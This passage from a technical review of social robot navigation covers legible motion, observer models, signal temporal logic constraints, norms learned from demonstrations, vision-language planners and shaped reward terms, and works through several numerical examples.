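The two properties differ because the denominator also counts how well the path fits every other intent. Suppose a robot will pass a walker on the left, and the walker initially thinks left and right are equally likely. In this invented example, driving straight on for the first few metres has a probability of 0.5 if the robot means to pass on the left and 0.4 if it means to pass on the right, so the walker's belief in "left" becomes 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. An early swerve to the left has a probability of only 0.2 if the robot means to pass on the left, but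 0.02 if it means to pass on the right, so the swerve raises the belief to 0.91. The two properties coincide when the efficient path for one intent would make no sense for any other.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people, who watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. On a score that rewards early correct guesses, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would score 2.5. The effect was small, with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation. HERB's predictable path was meant to match people's expectations, but it did so no better than the legible one. The experimenters asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One person thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

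Exaggeration can also go too far. An optimiser that maximises only legibility may keep bending the path, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped the path's cost, *C*(ξ) ≤ β, where a higher cost means less predictable motion. Among 297 people who each saw one of seven versions, legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident at β = 320 than at 40, and more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object. (The paper prints *p* = 0.45 for the difference in confidence, presumably by mistake, since the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.02.) The cap is a hard constraint on how unpredictable the motion may be, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of legibility.

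### A model of the observer, and a limit

To work out what a person believes, the robot needs a model of that person. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use a simplified form of Dragan's:

$$P(g \mid \xi) = \frac{e^{-C(\xi,g)/\lambda}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-C(\xi,g')/\lambda}}$$

Here *C*(ξ, *g*) is the cost of the observed path if the robot's intent were *g*. If cost means distance, an intent that would make the path a long detour has a high cost. The model assumes that people expect robots not to waste effort, so an intent's probability falls exponentially with its cost. λ represents inattention. As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of the lowest-cost intent, and as λ approaches infinity, all intents seem equally likely.

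With only two intents, left and right, the observer's confidence in the cheaper one is 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/λ)), where Δ is the difference between their costs. Suppose the robot intends to pass on the left and its path so far costs 1 less under "left" than under "right". An attentive walker with λ = 0.5 is 0.88 confident that the robot will pass on the left, while a walker with λ = 2, perhaps reading a phone, is only 0.62 confident.

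A designer could turn this into a constraint by requiring a confidence of at least 0.8 in the correct side while robot and walker are still 3 m apart. If the path has produced a cost gap of 1 by then, the robot meets the constraint for the first walker and breaks it for the second, with exactly the same motion. Solving for the gap shows how much more the second walker needs:

$$\Delta \ge \lambda \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39\,\lambda$$

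That is 0.69 for the attentive walker and 2.77 for the distracted one. A fourfold exaggeration may not fit in a narrow corridor, or it may look so odd that the observer model stops working. Checking the constraint requires both the robot's trajectory and a value of λ for someone the robot may never have met.

### Where the robot is going, or which side it will pass on

A walker in a corridor can usually see which end a robot is heading for. What they need to know is which side to take. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of intent, destination and passing side, in a laboratory hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long. Each of 45 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, walked back and forth putting stickers on easels at the two ends, while a Stretch 2 robot drove the opposite way at no more than 0.33 m/s. They met it head-on again and again. Every participant completed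 five trials of about 80 seconds in a balanced order, one with each controller:

- GL (goal-based legibility) makes the robot's end of the hallway as clear as possible.
- PL (passing-side legibility) signals a side assigned at random, and keeps to it.
- DPL (dynamic passing-side legibility) signals the side that the person seems less likely to take, and updates it during the approach.
- SM (Social Momentum), which Mavrogiannis had earlier developed with other colleagues, amplifies whichever passing side is emerging.
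- NL (no legibility) avoids collisions and heads for the goal without signalling.

Social Momentum uses angular momentum to measure which side the robot and a walker will pass each other on. As they pass, the line joining them turns clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on the side. The sign of the angular momentum gives the side, and its size, which grows with the sideways offset and the closing speed, shows how settled that side is. The controller favours motion that increases the size, as long as the predicted side stays the same.

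Goyal and colleagues used people's average acceleration to measure how abruptly they walked. They also asked them to rate the robot's competence and discomfort on nine-point scales, and to rate their own workload. They later added two measures calculated from the recorded motion. Conflict-resolution time is how long before their closest approach the person and robot settled on courses that would keep their centres at least 0.8 m apart. Robot responsibility is the share of the avoiding done by the robot rather than the person.

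| | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time (s) | Robot responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| DPL | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| PL | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| NL | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GL | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

People rated SM and DPL as more competent than NL and PL (*p* < 0.05) and than GL (*p* < 0.001). They also walked more smoothly with all three passing-side controllers than with NL (*p* < 0.05 for PL and DPL, *p* < 0.01 for SM) or GL (*p* < 0.01). GL did worst on every measure in the table, though its ratings were not reliably below NL's. Legible and predictable motion coincide in this case, because the clearest way to indicate the far end of a hallway is to drive straight at it. But a person was in the way, and participants complained that the robot "ignored my location". Adding a legibility objective therefore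 doesn't help if it conveys the wrong intent.

People walked more smoothly beside PL than beside NL, and the conflict was resolved almost a second earlier, yet they rated the two equally competent. Some found PL's fixed choice of side unresponsive. DPL, which adapts, earned better ratings than PL, but there was no reliable difference in how smoothly people walked. A designer therefore needs both trajectories and ratings, because each shows a benefit that the other doesn't.

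People's answers to the study's most direct question, whether they could tell quickly and accurately "where the robot wants to go", did not differ reliably between controllers. In a hallway with two ends, the answer is obvious under every controller, so the question probably missed the intent that mattered. Conflict-resolution time depends on both the robot's and the walker's velocities, so it gets longer if the robot moves aside early, even if the walker has understood nothing. The robot did take a larger share of the avoiding under the passing-side controllers (though even under SM the person did 77% of it), so some of the benefit may come from the robot giving way rather than from people reading its intent.

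People in this study walked at about 1.11 m/s, so they and the robot approached each other at roughly 1.44 m/s and would cover the 3 m limit in 2.1 s. SM's average of 1.63 s means that it resolved the conflict when they were about 2.3 m apart. Clearance and confidence are different measures, but requiring the robot's intent to be clear at 3 m looks ambitious even for SM, which resolved conflicts earliest.

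Signalling seems to help independently of local custom, which is another possible explanation for the results. Across the study, 69% of encounters ended with the person and robot passing on the customary side. GL and NL followed the custom most often (81% and 76%), because they left the choice to the person, but they rated lowest or near it on competence. PL went against the custom about half the time and still resolved conflicts earlier than either. Custom could also help, by changing what people believe before the robot acts. Goyal's observer model leaves out this prior, *P*(*g*) in Bayes' rule. If the distracted walker from the example starts out 0.69 confident in the customary side, a cost gap of 1 raises that to 0.79, almost enough to meet the limit. If the robot signals the other side just as clearly, the walker's confidence in that side is only 0.43.

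### Walkers who are not paying attention

For the second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited 45 new participants, who did the same sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. Each person did one trial with each of DPL, SM and NL. The participants from the first study served as the attentive comparison group. The phone task did distract people, who reported a mental demand of 8.58 out of 21, compared with 4.14 without it, and moved at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11 m/s.

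The distracted walkers' ratings did not differ reliably between the three controllers, but their movements did. They accelerated less beside SM than beside NL (*p* < 0.05), and the difference for DPL was in the same direction but not significant. Conflict-resolution times were 2.35 s for SM, 1.78 s for DPL and 0.81 s for NL, all reliably different (*p* < 0.01). The robot's share of the avoiding was 0.24, 0.23 and 0.20, in the same order. One explanation Goyal and colleagues offer is that distracted people respond to motion at the edge of their vision without forming an opinion about it. If so, a comfort survey could miss a real benefit.

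Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible controllers would do better under distraction than without it, but they found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any controller. With 45 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate change. The advantage of SM over NL in smoothness seemed to grow with walking speed, but the overall test for this was not significant. The robot was limited to 0.33 m/s, so both studies provide little evidence about faster encounters.

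Under the observer model, distracted people should need longer to work out the robot's intent, but conflicts were resolved earlier than in the first study (all three conflict-resolution times are longer, and a longer time means earlier resolution). Slower walking explains some of the increase, since covering the same distance takes more time, but not all of it, because NL's time nearly tripled. Perhaps people who were busy with a phone picked a side early and stayed on it. Goyal and colleagues don't report a test of this difference between the groups, and they did not estimate λ for anyone, so the values 0.5 and 2 are only illustrative. Walkers with phones would also be a distribution shift for a policy trained only among attentive simulated people.

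### Legibility as one weight among several

All five controllers in these studies are planners, not learned policies. They use model predictive control, which means that the robot repeatedly simulates many short futures, gives each a cost, carries out the start of a good one and then plans again. Here it sampled 250 futures of three seconds each, assuming that the person would keep their current velocity. The cost is a weighted sum:

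$$J = a_F J_F + a_L J_L$$

*J*_F covers safety, efficiency and obstacles. *J*_L falls as the modelled observer becomes more confident in the robot's actual intent, and confidence at earlier moments counts more. Legibility is therefore a preference, like a distance rule written as a penalty. If a clear signal would reduce progress too much, the planner gives a weaker one, with no minimum confidence required. Goyal and colleagues tuned each controller separately, so the comparison is between five tuned systems.

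*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) also uses weights to build legibility into a planner, but for a robot that carries orders to restaurant tables. In this setting, the destination is the right intent to convey, since customers want to know whether the robot is coming to them. The planner first works out the ordinary path to each person the robot might be serving. It then looks for a path whose direction of travel is similar to that of the ordinary path to the actual customer and different from those of the other paths. Only stretches inside the customer's 120° field of view count toward legibility, and another term encourages the robot to stay within view.

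Amirian and colleagues showed 132 people simulated video from a customer's seat and asked which of two customers the robot was approaching. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, with the first quarter of the path counting for more than half. Guessing would score 0.5. The legible planner's average lay between 0.75 and 0.85, and the ordinary planner's between 0.5 and 0.6. They don't state the level of these intervals, though 95% would be usual. The legible planner's whole advantage came in the first half of the path, and by the third quarter there was no reliable difference.

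Amirian and colleagues expected a highly legible path to score at least 0.8, and acknowledged that theirs only partly met this. The threshold applies to what real people understood, which is close to what a legibility constraint would need, but they applied it after the experiment and the planner did not use it. How to weight the planner's terms remains an open problem. When the terms conflict, the robot may zigzag to avoid resembling the wrong paths.

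A robot can also signal what it is about to do with flashing lights, a display, an arrow projected on the floor or a sound. An arrow can point left before the robot moves left, which is useful where there is no room for an exaggerated swerve. But people have to notice the signal and know what it means, and someone wearing earbuds may not hear a sound. Amirian and colleagues review several such devices and caution that they may not suit every robot or setting.

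### What learned policies do about legibility

Most research on learning legible motion concerns robot arms. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) describes three ways to learn it with reinforcement learning. The first rewards the robot when a real person guesses its goal correctly and early. The second uses distances to the right and wrong goals instead of a person, and the third uses a simulated observer. In all three, the reward also includes terms for performance, such as a short or smooth path.

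They also tested how well such formulas match human judgement. In the main test, 640 people watched part or all of an arm's movement and guessed which of three objects it was reaching for. Across ten formulas, the correlation with people's success was mostly around 0.5 in size, and it was negative for the reward formulas because their terms favouring short paths outweighed the legibility terms, while people guessed better after seeing more of the path. A reward with "legibility" in its name may therefore mostly measure something else, but this doesn't show that a policy trained on it would move illegibly, since the negative correlation comes partly from comparing clips of different lengths. In a smaller test, people's success also depended on their viewing angle, which most of the formulas ignore.

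An observer model can be learned from people's answers, which avoids guessing at their cost function. However, according to *SLOT-V* (2022), a policy trained this way needs retraining, and often new data, before it can work in a new environment. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a more general framework, the policy-legible Markov decision process, in which the reward for each action is the probability that an observer would infer the right objective from it.

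Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate a movement by gradually refining random noise. One of them, Legibility Diffuser, requires hand-tuned weights, as *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) matches Legibility Diffuser on legibility and adds a setting that ranges from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). A setting of 0.8 calls for fairly expressive motion, but doesn't ensure that an observer will be 80% confident about the robot's goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to robots that help a person carry out a task, where the robot's motion has to show which goal it has inferred for the person.

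None of these learned methods enforces a minimum level of legibility. Searches found no learned navigation policy that rewards legibility directly or enforces a minimum, though one may exist. SA-CADRL, the policy trained to pass on the right, comes nearest because a consistent side is easier to guess, but its reward does not include a model of an observer. In principle, a designer could count every encounter in which the modelled confidence is below 0.8 at 3 m and treat the count as a cost in a CMDP. The policy would then satisfy the constraint as measured by the model, but whether real walkers understood it would depend on the choice of *C* and λ.

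## How is a constraint written so that a machine can check it?

To limit how often a pedestrian misreads the robot, a designer needs a test that a computer can run on every encounter. Requirements about distance, speed and local custom need such tests too. People state these requirements in sentences like "slow down near people", which someone has to turn into a test with a definite answer. There are four main ways to do this, and each loses a different part of the meaning.

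| Form | Example | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with a limit | At most two time steps per trip with a gap under 0.5 m | How often the robot breaks a rule, on average | When, on which trip, and for how long at a stretch |
| Region in state space | All the combinations of gap and speed that the robot may be in | What is acceptable at any instant | Order and deadlines |
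| Temporal-logic formula | If someone is within 0.8 m, make room within three seconds | Order, duration and deadlines | Anything that isn't a measured signal |
| Norm inferred from demonstrations or language | Recordings of considerate driving, or "don't cut between people who are talking" | Customs that nobody has put into numbers | An explicit limit to check |

Traffic rules can supply many of the constraints for cars. *ACME* (2026), a dataset of social navigation from several cultures, notes that mobile service robots have no such rules and must follow informal, often implicit guidelines.

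### Scoring a trip against a formula

Take a rule with two clauses. The robot must always keep a surface gap of at least 0.5 m, and whenever the gap is under 1.2 m, its speed must be at or below 0.5 m/s. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. With *g* for the gap and *v* for the speed, the rule becomes

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\,(g \ge 0.5)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\,(g < 1.2 \Rightarrow v \le 0.5)$$

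**G** means "always", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". STL also has **F** ("eventually") and **U** ("until"). A designer can attach a time window to any of the three temporal operators, **G**, **F** and **U**.

A recorded trip either satisfies the formula or breaks it, but STL also provides a score, called robustness, that shows by how much. The score is positive when the trip satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung and Pavone, 2022) explains how to calculate it. A condition such as *g* ≥ 0.5 scores *g* − 0.5. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. "If A then B" takes the higher of B's score and the negative of A's score, because the rule holds whenever A is false.

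Suppose the robot approaches someone and records three time steps:

| Step | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | *g* − 0.5 (gap clause) | *g* − 1.2 | 0.5 − *v* | Higher of the two (speed clause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gap clause's score is its lowest value, 0.2. The speed clause scores −0.1 because at step 2 the robot was within 1.2 m and still moving at 0.6 m/s. The whole formula gets the lower score, −0.1, so the robot broke the rule at step 2.

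The score did not indicate this at step 1, when the robot was moving at 0.9 m/s and had 0.3 m left to slow down. The formula covers only the current gap and speed, so a policy has to learn to brake early. A positive score also wouldn't prove that the robot could stop in time. At 0.5 m/s, this rule accepts a gap of 0.5 m, but the separation formula for industrial robots requires 0.67 m before margins are added.

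Because the rule contains no deadline, a region in state space would have served just as well. The robot may be in any state where

$$h(g,v) = \min\big(g-0.5,\;\max(g-1.2,\;0.5-v)\big) \ge 0$$

and the STL score is simply the lowest value of *h* during the trip. The advantage of STL shows when timing matters, as in

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(g < 0.8 \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,(g \ge 0.8)\big)$$

which lets the robot come within 0.8 m of a person as long as it makes room again within three seconds. Twenty separate intrusions of one second each satisfy this formula, and a single intrusion of twenty seconds breaks it, although a cost that counts time steps would be the same for both. Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, make this argument for a rule that a robot must leave grass within five seconds of entering it.

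According to *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), STL can't specify spatial interactions between agents, but a related logic called STREL can. A designer might partly work around this limit by computing an extra signal, such as the robot's distance from the line between two people, but another program would still have to decide whether those two are talking.

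### What a single score hides

Suppose the gap at step 3 had been 0.41 m instead of 0.7 m. The robot would then have broken the gap clause as well, by 9 cm, but the overall score would still be −0.1 because the minimum depends only on the worst clause. This is a problem for training because an algorithm that tries to raise the score will at first work only on the speed at step 2 and learn nothing from the gap violation.

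One remedy is a smooth minimum, which Ruo, Sabattini and Villani (2024), in *CBF-Based Motion Planning for Socially Responsible Robot Navigation Guaranteeing STL Specification*, use to combine the parts of a formula:

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_i e^{-\eta\rho_i}$$

Here ρᵢ is the score of clause *i*, and the result approaches the true minimum as η grows. With η = 10, the original scores of 0.2 and −0.1 give −0.105, and a small improvement in the gap clause raises the total by about 5% of that improvement. The smooth minimum is never above the true one, so a positive value guarantees that the robot has met every clause. However, it can also give false alarms. With η = 1, scores of 0.2 and 0.1 give −0.54, although the robot has met both clauses. *SAFE-SMART* (2025), a method for evaluating black-box policies, instead uses the average score alongside the worst one. A designer can also avoid a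 joint score by ranking the clauses, as *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) does with norms in first-order logic.

The example also compares metres with metres per second. At step 2, the robot could have met the speed clause by staying 0.2 m further away or driving 0.1 m/s slower, and the score is −0.1 because 0.1 is the smaller number. If the designer had measured speed in kilometres per hour, the excess speed would be 0.36, so 0.2 would be the smaller number and the score would be −0.2. The choice of units therefore affects how bad the violation looks and whether training adjusts the robot's distance or its speed, but not whether the robot broke the rule.

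Dividing each margin by a scale, say 0.5 m for distances and 0.5 m/s for speeds, removes the units. Choosing these scales means deciding that half a metre matters as much as half a metre per second, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing a penalty weight. In *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026) propose a logic that builds on STL but describes whole paths, keeps geometry separate from logic, and can reflect preferences between behaviours.

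### Temporal logic in robots that learn

Leung and Pavone used the score to train a neural network that drove a simulated car-like robot. The training loss weighted violations a hundred times as heavily as surplus margin. When they trained on the score alone, the robot always passed to the right of an obstacle, so it missed a region it was supposed to visit whenever that region lay on the left. Adding 32 demonstrations that a person recorded with a game controller fixed this. The robot satisfied its formula in 91 of 100 simulated runs, and in all 100 when the software also corrected the network during the run. Leung and Pavone offer no guarantee for other cases. A second experiment, modelled on a road construction site, required the robot to stay below 0.55 m/s within 1.2 m of an obstacle, a clause much like the one above. Neither experiment included people for the robot to navigate around.

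*Socially Acceptable Bipedal Navigation* (Shamsah and Zhao, 2023) applied STL to Digit, a two-legged humanoid. A network learned from recordings of pedestrian crowds to propose the next 3.2 s of Digit's path, given the robot's goal and the people within 4 m. STL formulas limited the forward speed, the sideways speed and the change of heading between steps, and any violation added to the training loss. In simulation, Digit consistently fell when the network had trained without these STL terms. Adding them barely affected how closely the paths matched those of real pedestrians.

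These formulas keep Digit upright and do not refer to people. Its behaviour around people comes from imitating crowds and from a separate constraint that keeps it at least 0.2 (presumably metres, as the paper gives no unit) from the position of the nearest pedestrian. If that position is the centre of the person's body, 0.2 m is about half a shoulder width and leaves no room for Digit. Penalising violations of the locomotion formulas in the training loss made them much rarer but did not rule them out, although the abstract describes locomotion safety as "formally enforced". *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Robot Navigation via Social Zonotope Network Model Predictive Control* (Shamsah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tests a successor on the real Digit among pedestrians. The successor predicts the area that each person could reach and enlarges Digit's own area to allow for personal space, but STL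 again covers only locomotion.

Ruo and colleagues use STL mainly for deadlines, and their system has no learned component. In their simulation, a robot guides a person through a train station, and the formula gives a time window for each of four destinations. The robot finished in 47 s, with 60 s allowed. A separate constraint, outside the formula, requires the robot to slow from 1.5 to 1.05 m/s near obstacles. As printed, this constraint limits the size of *v*ₓ + *v*ᵧ, the sum of the robot's velocities in two directions. If these are 1 and −1 m/s, the sum is zero, so the robot complies with any limit while moving diagonally at 1.4 m/s. This is probably a notation error, but a computer would check the constraint exactly as written. A companion paper, *CBF-Based STL Motion Planning for Social Navigation in Crowded Environment* (Ruo, Sabattini and Villani, 2024), adds a constraint that keeps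 the guided person in the robot's field of view.

Other researchers have inferred STL formulas from recorded encounters between people and robots and built a planner that favours paths with a high STL score when someone approaches.

Several papers from 2026 use STL or a similar logic to steer a policy after training. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) use a second network to predict the results of a diffusion policy's proposed actions. The STL score of that prediction steers the actions towards compliance. On a task where a robot arm moves a can, violations fell from over 80% to 4%, and the arm still succeeded every time. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) point out that robustness scores often help little with goals defined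 by meaning rather than position. They train a predictor to estimate the outcomes of each proposed action, and use a simpler temporal logic to choose between the proposals. Their tests included a navigation environment and a real robot.

STL formulas can also be derived from behaviour. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, generate a formula that describes what a trained policy does. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) infers formulas from groups of similar trajectories and uses them as soft constraints when predicting where others will go. But of the robots described here, only Digit combines STL, a learned component and pedestrians, and its formulas are about keeping its balance. The rule about speed near people at the start of this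 section is simple to write, but these projects don't show how well a learned policy would follow it in a crowd.

### Learning the rule from demonstrations

A designer has to know a rule to write it as a formula. The alternative is for the robot to learn the rule by watching people. Researchers have tried both approaches with the custom of keeping right. According to *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), one team coded the custom as a constraint in 2009, and in 2018 Johnson and Kuipers had a robot wheelchair learn it by observing pedestrians.

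The older way to learn from observation is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it because social navigation depends on poorly understood cues. Designers can also use it to find the weights of several norms in a navigation cost, as *SoGuDiff* (2026) notes. The result is a set of trade-offs, which might show that people accept 10 cm less room to save half a second. It doesn't give a limit that they refuse to cross.

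Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from people's behaviour. It starts from a reward the designer already knows, such as arriving quickly, and identifies places or actions that people avoided even though the reward favoured them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early paper on the idea, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews the field.

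Suppose two people are talking in a lobby, and walking between them would save 2 m. Suppose also that 73% of walkers would take this shortcut if no rule forbade it. Without a rule, the probability that three walkers in a row would go around is about 2%. The probability that twenty would is negligible, so if twenty do, the algorithm infers that the space between the two people is off limits.

Demonstrations show what people did, but not what they had to avoid. The twenty walkers may have gone around a wet floor. If cutting through had been the longer route, nobody would have taken it anyway, so its absence from the data would not be evidence of a constraint. Numerical limits are even harder to recover. *Video2STL* (2026) describes a technique in which the designer writes a formula with blanks, such as **G**(*g* ≥ *a*), and an algorithm finds the values of *a* for which the demonstrations satisfy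 it. If the closest pass in the recordings was 0.9 m, every value up to 0.9 m fits. The demonstrators may have been following a 0.9 m rule, or a 0.5 m rule in a corridor wide enough to leave more room. A single careless pass at 0.2 m would exclude every value above 0.2 m.

Demonstrations by robots are more relevant than recordings of pedestrians, since people don't want the same distance from a robot as from one another. The best-known collection, the Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND; Karnan et al., 2022), contains demonstrations of robots navigating crowded public spaces. But if all the demonstrations are compliant, as the name suggests, they don't show at what point a robot's behavior stops being compliant.

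The most direct way to answer the objection is to collect bad examples too. Jafari and colleagues cite NavWareSet, a dataset that covers both compliant and non-compliant robot navigation. If all the compliant passes in such a dataset had gaps above 0.6 m and all the non-compliant ones had gaps below 0.4 m, the limit would have to lie between 0.4 m and 0.6 m.

A designer can also write the essential rules by hand and learn only the rest. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) describes a technique that imitates people but restricts which actions are available in each state. For cars, *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses signal temporal logic (STL) to learn one person's preferences while still ranking behaviour that follows the rules above behaviour that breaks them, even when the data contain few violations.

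Both replies add information that ordinary demonstrations lack, so the objection largely holds. Demonstrations alone are a poor source for a limit that protects people from injury. They are better suited to customs such as which side to pass on, where examples are plentiful and a mistake does little harm, although a robot would need new examples wherever the custom differs.

### Asking a vision-language model

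A vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. Its training data include a lot about how people behave, so a designer can show it a scene and ask what would be considerate, without collecting demonstrations first. This could fill a gap, because *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the usual geometric planners do not represent intent or social norms.

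General-purpose models have not always been good at this. *Social-LLaVA* (2025) introduced SNEI, a set of human annotations of scenes from SCAND, to teach a model about social interactions. Human judges scored the model's answers on 50 tasks above those of GPT-4V and Gemini, though both now have much stronger successors. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a geometric planner finds several collision-free paths, and a fine-tuned model only has to choose the most considerate one. In four social settings, the robot spent less time in people's personal space with this method than with any other method compared.

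In *Think When It Matters*, Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) use the model only when the robot has recently been too close to people. Their system, HUMA, normally follows a reinforcement-learning policy called Falcon. HUMA tracks the share of recent time steps in which the robot's centre was more than 1.0 m from every person's centre, which for their robot and simulated people means a surface gap of more than 0.45 m. When that share drops too low, a model with about two billion parameters takes over and plans the next eight moves. Its prompt contains fixed social rules and the position of the goal. The model may describe the scene in words, but it gives the robot a list of moves such as "left" or "stop", not a norm that other software could check.

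These are the results in Social-HM3D, a benchmark of simulated indoor scenes. NavThinker is a competing method that combines planning with reinforcement learning.

| | Trips that reached the goal (%) | Trips with a human collision (%) | Time steps with enough distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMA, simulator frozen while the model runs | 62.1 | 34.5 | 92.3 |
| HUMA, realistic timing | 56.9 | 40.2 | 91.6 |
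| NavThinker | 59.5 | 39.1 | 89.9 |
| Falcon | 56.3 | 41.2 | 89.8 |

Each call to the model takes about 2.4 s, long enough for someone walking at 1.34 m/s to cover 3.2 m. In the headline results, everyone in the simulation stands still during that time. With realistic timing, HUMA reaches the goal less often than NavThinker, hits people slightly more often, and barely improves on Falcon, the policy it is built on, though it keeps its distance more consistently than either. HUMA's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 174 trips, so even its lead over NavThinker with the simulator frozen is probably about five trips, which could easily be chance. HUMA's lead is much larger on a second benchmark, Social-MP3D, where its success rate is 70.4% to Falcon's 51.7%, but Ahmadi and colleagues report results with realistic timing only for the first benchmark.

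The paper acknowledges that HUMA reacts to intrusions instead of predicting them. It also reports that the model often handles the immediate situation correctly and then fills the rest of its eight-move plan with "forward". In the trial on a real robot, a motion-capture system in the room supplied people's positions, so it didn't test whether the robot could detect an intrusion by itself.

Another of their tests shows that a designer can't assume a robot will follow a norm just because its model explains the norm convincingly. They trained the model on two sets of annotated scenes, SNEI and MUSON, and compared its answers with reference answers. Without extra training, the model chose the right action 82.5% of the time. Training on SNEI raised this to 85.0%. Training on MUSON made its explanations much more similar to the reference explanations, but it then chose the right action only 76.2%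 of the time.

To keep the rules checkable, Sakano and colleagues suggest that people translate them into STL by hand, and that the vision-language model only label the parts of the camera image that the formulas refer to, such as grass, water or pavement. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments, and it assumes that the translation is correct. In *Video2STL*, the model also generates the formula, which saves labour. A computer can then check precisely whether the robot satisfies the formula, but not whether the formula is right for the people in front of the robot.

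## Can a robot be trained to respect several constraints at once?

Once a designer has a test for each requirement, the results can be used in training in two ways. In reward shaping, they become penalties with fixed weights. Alternatively, they become costs with limits, and the training algorithm finds the weights. Most crowd-navigation policies still rely on reward shaping, and two examples from 2026 show how much the designer has to decide by hand.

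### Two shaped rewards, term by term

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) trains a wheeled robot whose lidar sits at ankle height and so detects mostly legs. Every 0.15 s, the robot receives the sum of seven terms. In the table, *v* is its speed, *v*ₘₐₓ its top speed and *d*ᵢ its distance from person *i*.

| Term | Reward per time step |
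|---|---|
| Progress | Proportional to the distance gained towards the goal |
| Time | −0.02 |
| Speed | +0.02 *v*/*v*ₘₐₓ, or zero if someone is in the yield zone |
| Heading | Up to +0.005 *v*/*v*ₘₐₓ for driving towards the goal |
| Smoothness | −0.5 times the change in the rate of turn |
| Comfort | −0.15 (1 − *d*ᵢ/0.5)(1 + *v*/*v*ₘₐₓ) for each person within 0.5 m |
| Yielding | +0.1*u* at 0.1 m/s or slower, −0.1*uv* above that |

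The yield zone is a 90° sector that extends 1.5 m ahead of the robot, and *u* rises from 0 at its edge to 1 at the robot's centre. The episode ends with a bonus for reaching the goal or a penalty for failure. The penalty for colliding with a person is 50 if the robot was moving and the person was in the yield zone, and 3.5 otherwise, for instance if someone walks into a stationary robot. This sensibly limits the robot's responsibility to collisions it could have prevented.

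The comfort penalty grows with speed, as the passing experiments suggest it should, but only relative to the robot's top speed. A robot with a top speed of 0.2 m/s therefore gets the same penalty at full speed as one with a top speed of 2 m/s. This follows the text, which uses *v*ₘₐₓ, whereas the printed equation divides by an undefined "comfort" speed. Distance is measured to the centre of the person's body. The robot has a radius of 0.2 m and the simulated body a radius of 0.4 m, so if the code matches the description, the penalty begins only after the two circles overlap by 10 cm. The simulator allows this overlap because it counts collisions with people's shoes but not with their bodies.

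So the yielding term has most of the influence, and it can reward the robot for standing still. If the robot stops 0.75 m in front of someone, *u* is 0.5, so it gains 0.05 for yielding and loses 0.02 for time. That is a net reward of 0.03 at every step for as long as both of them stand there. The trained policy doesn't seem to exploit this, since it ran out of time in only 0.7% of test episodes, but the formula allows it.

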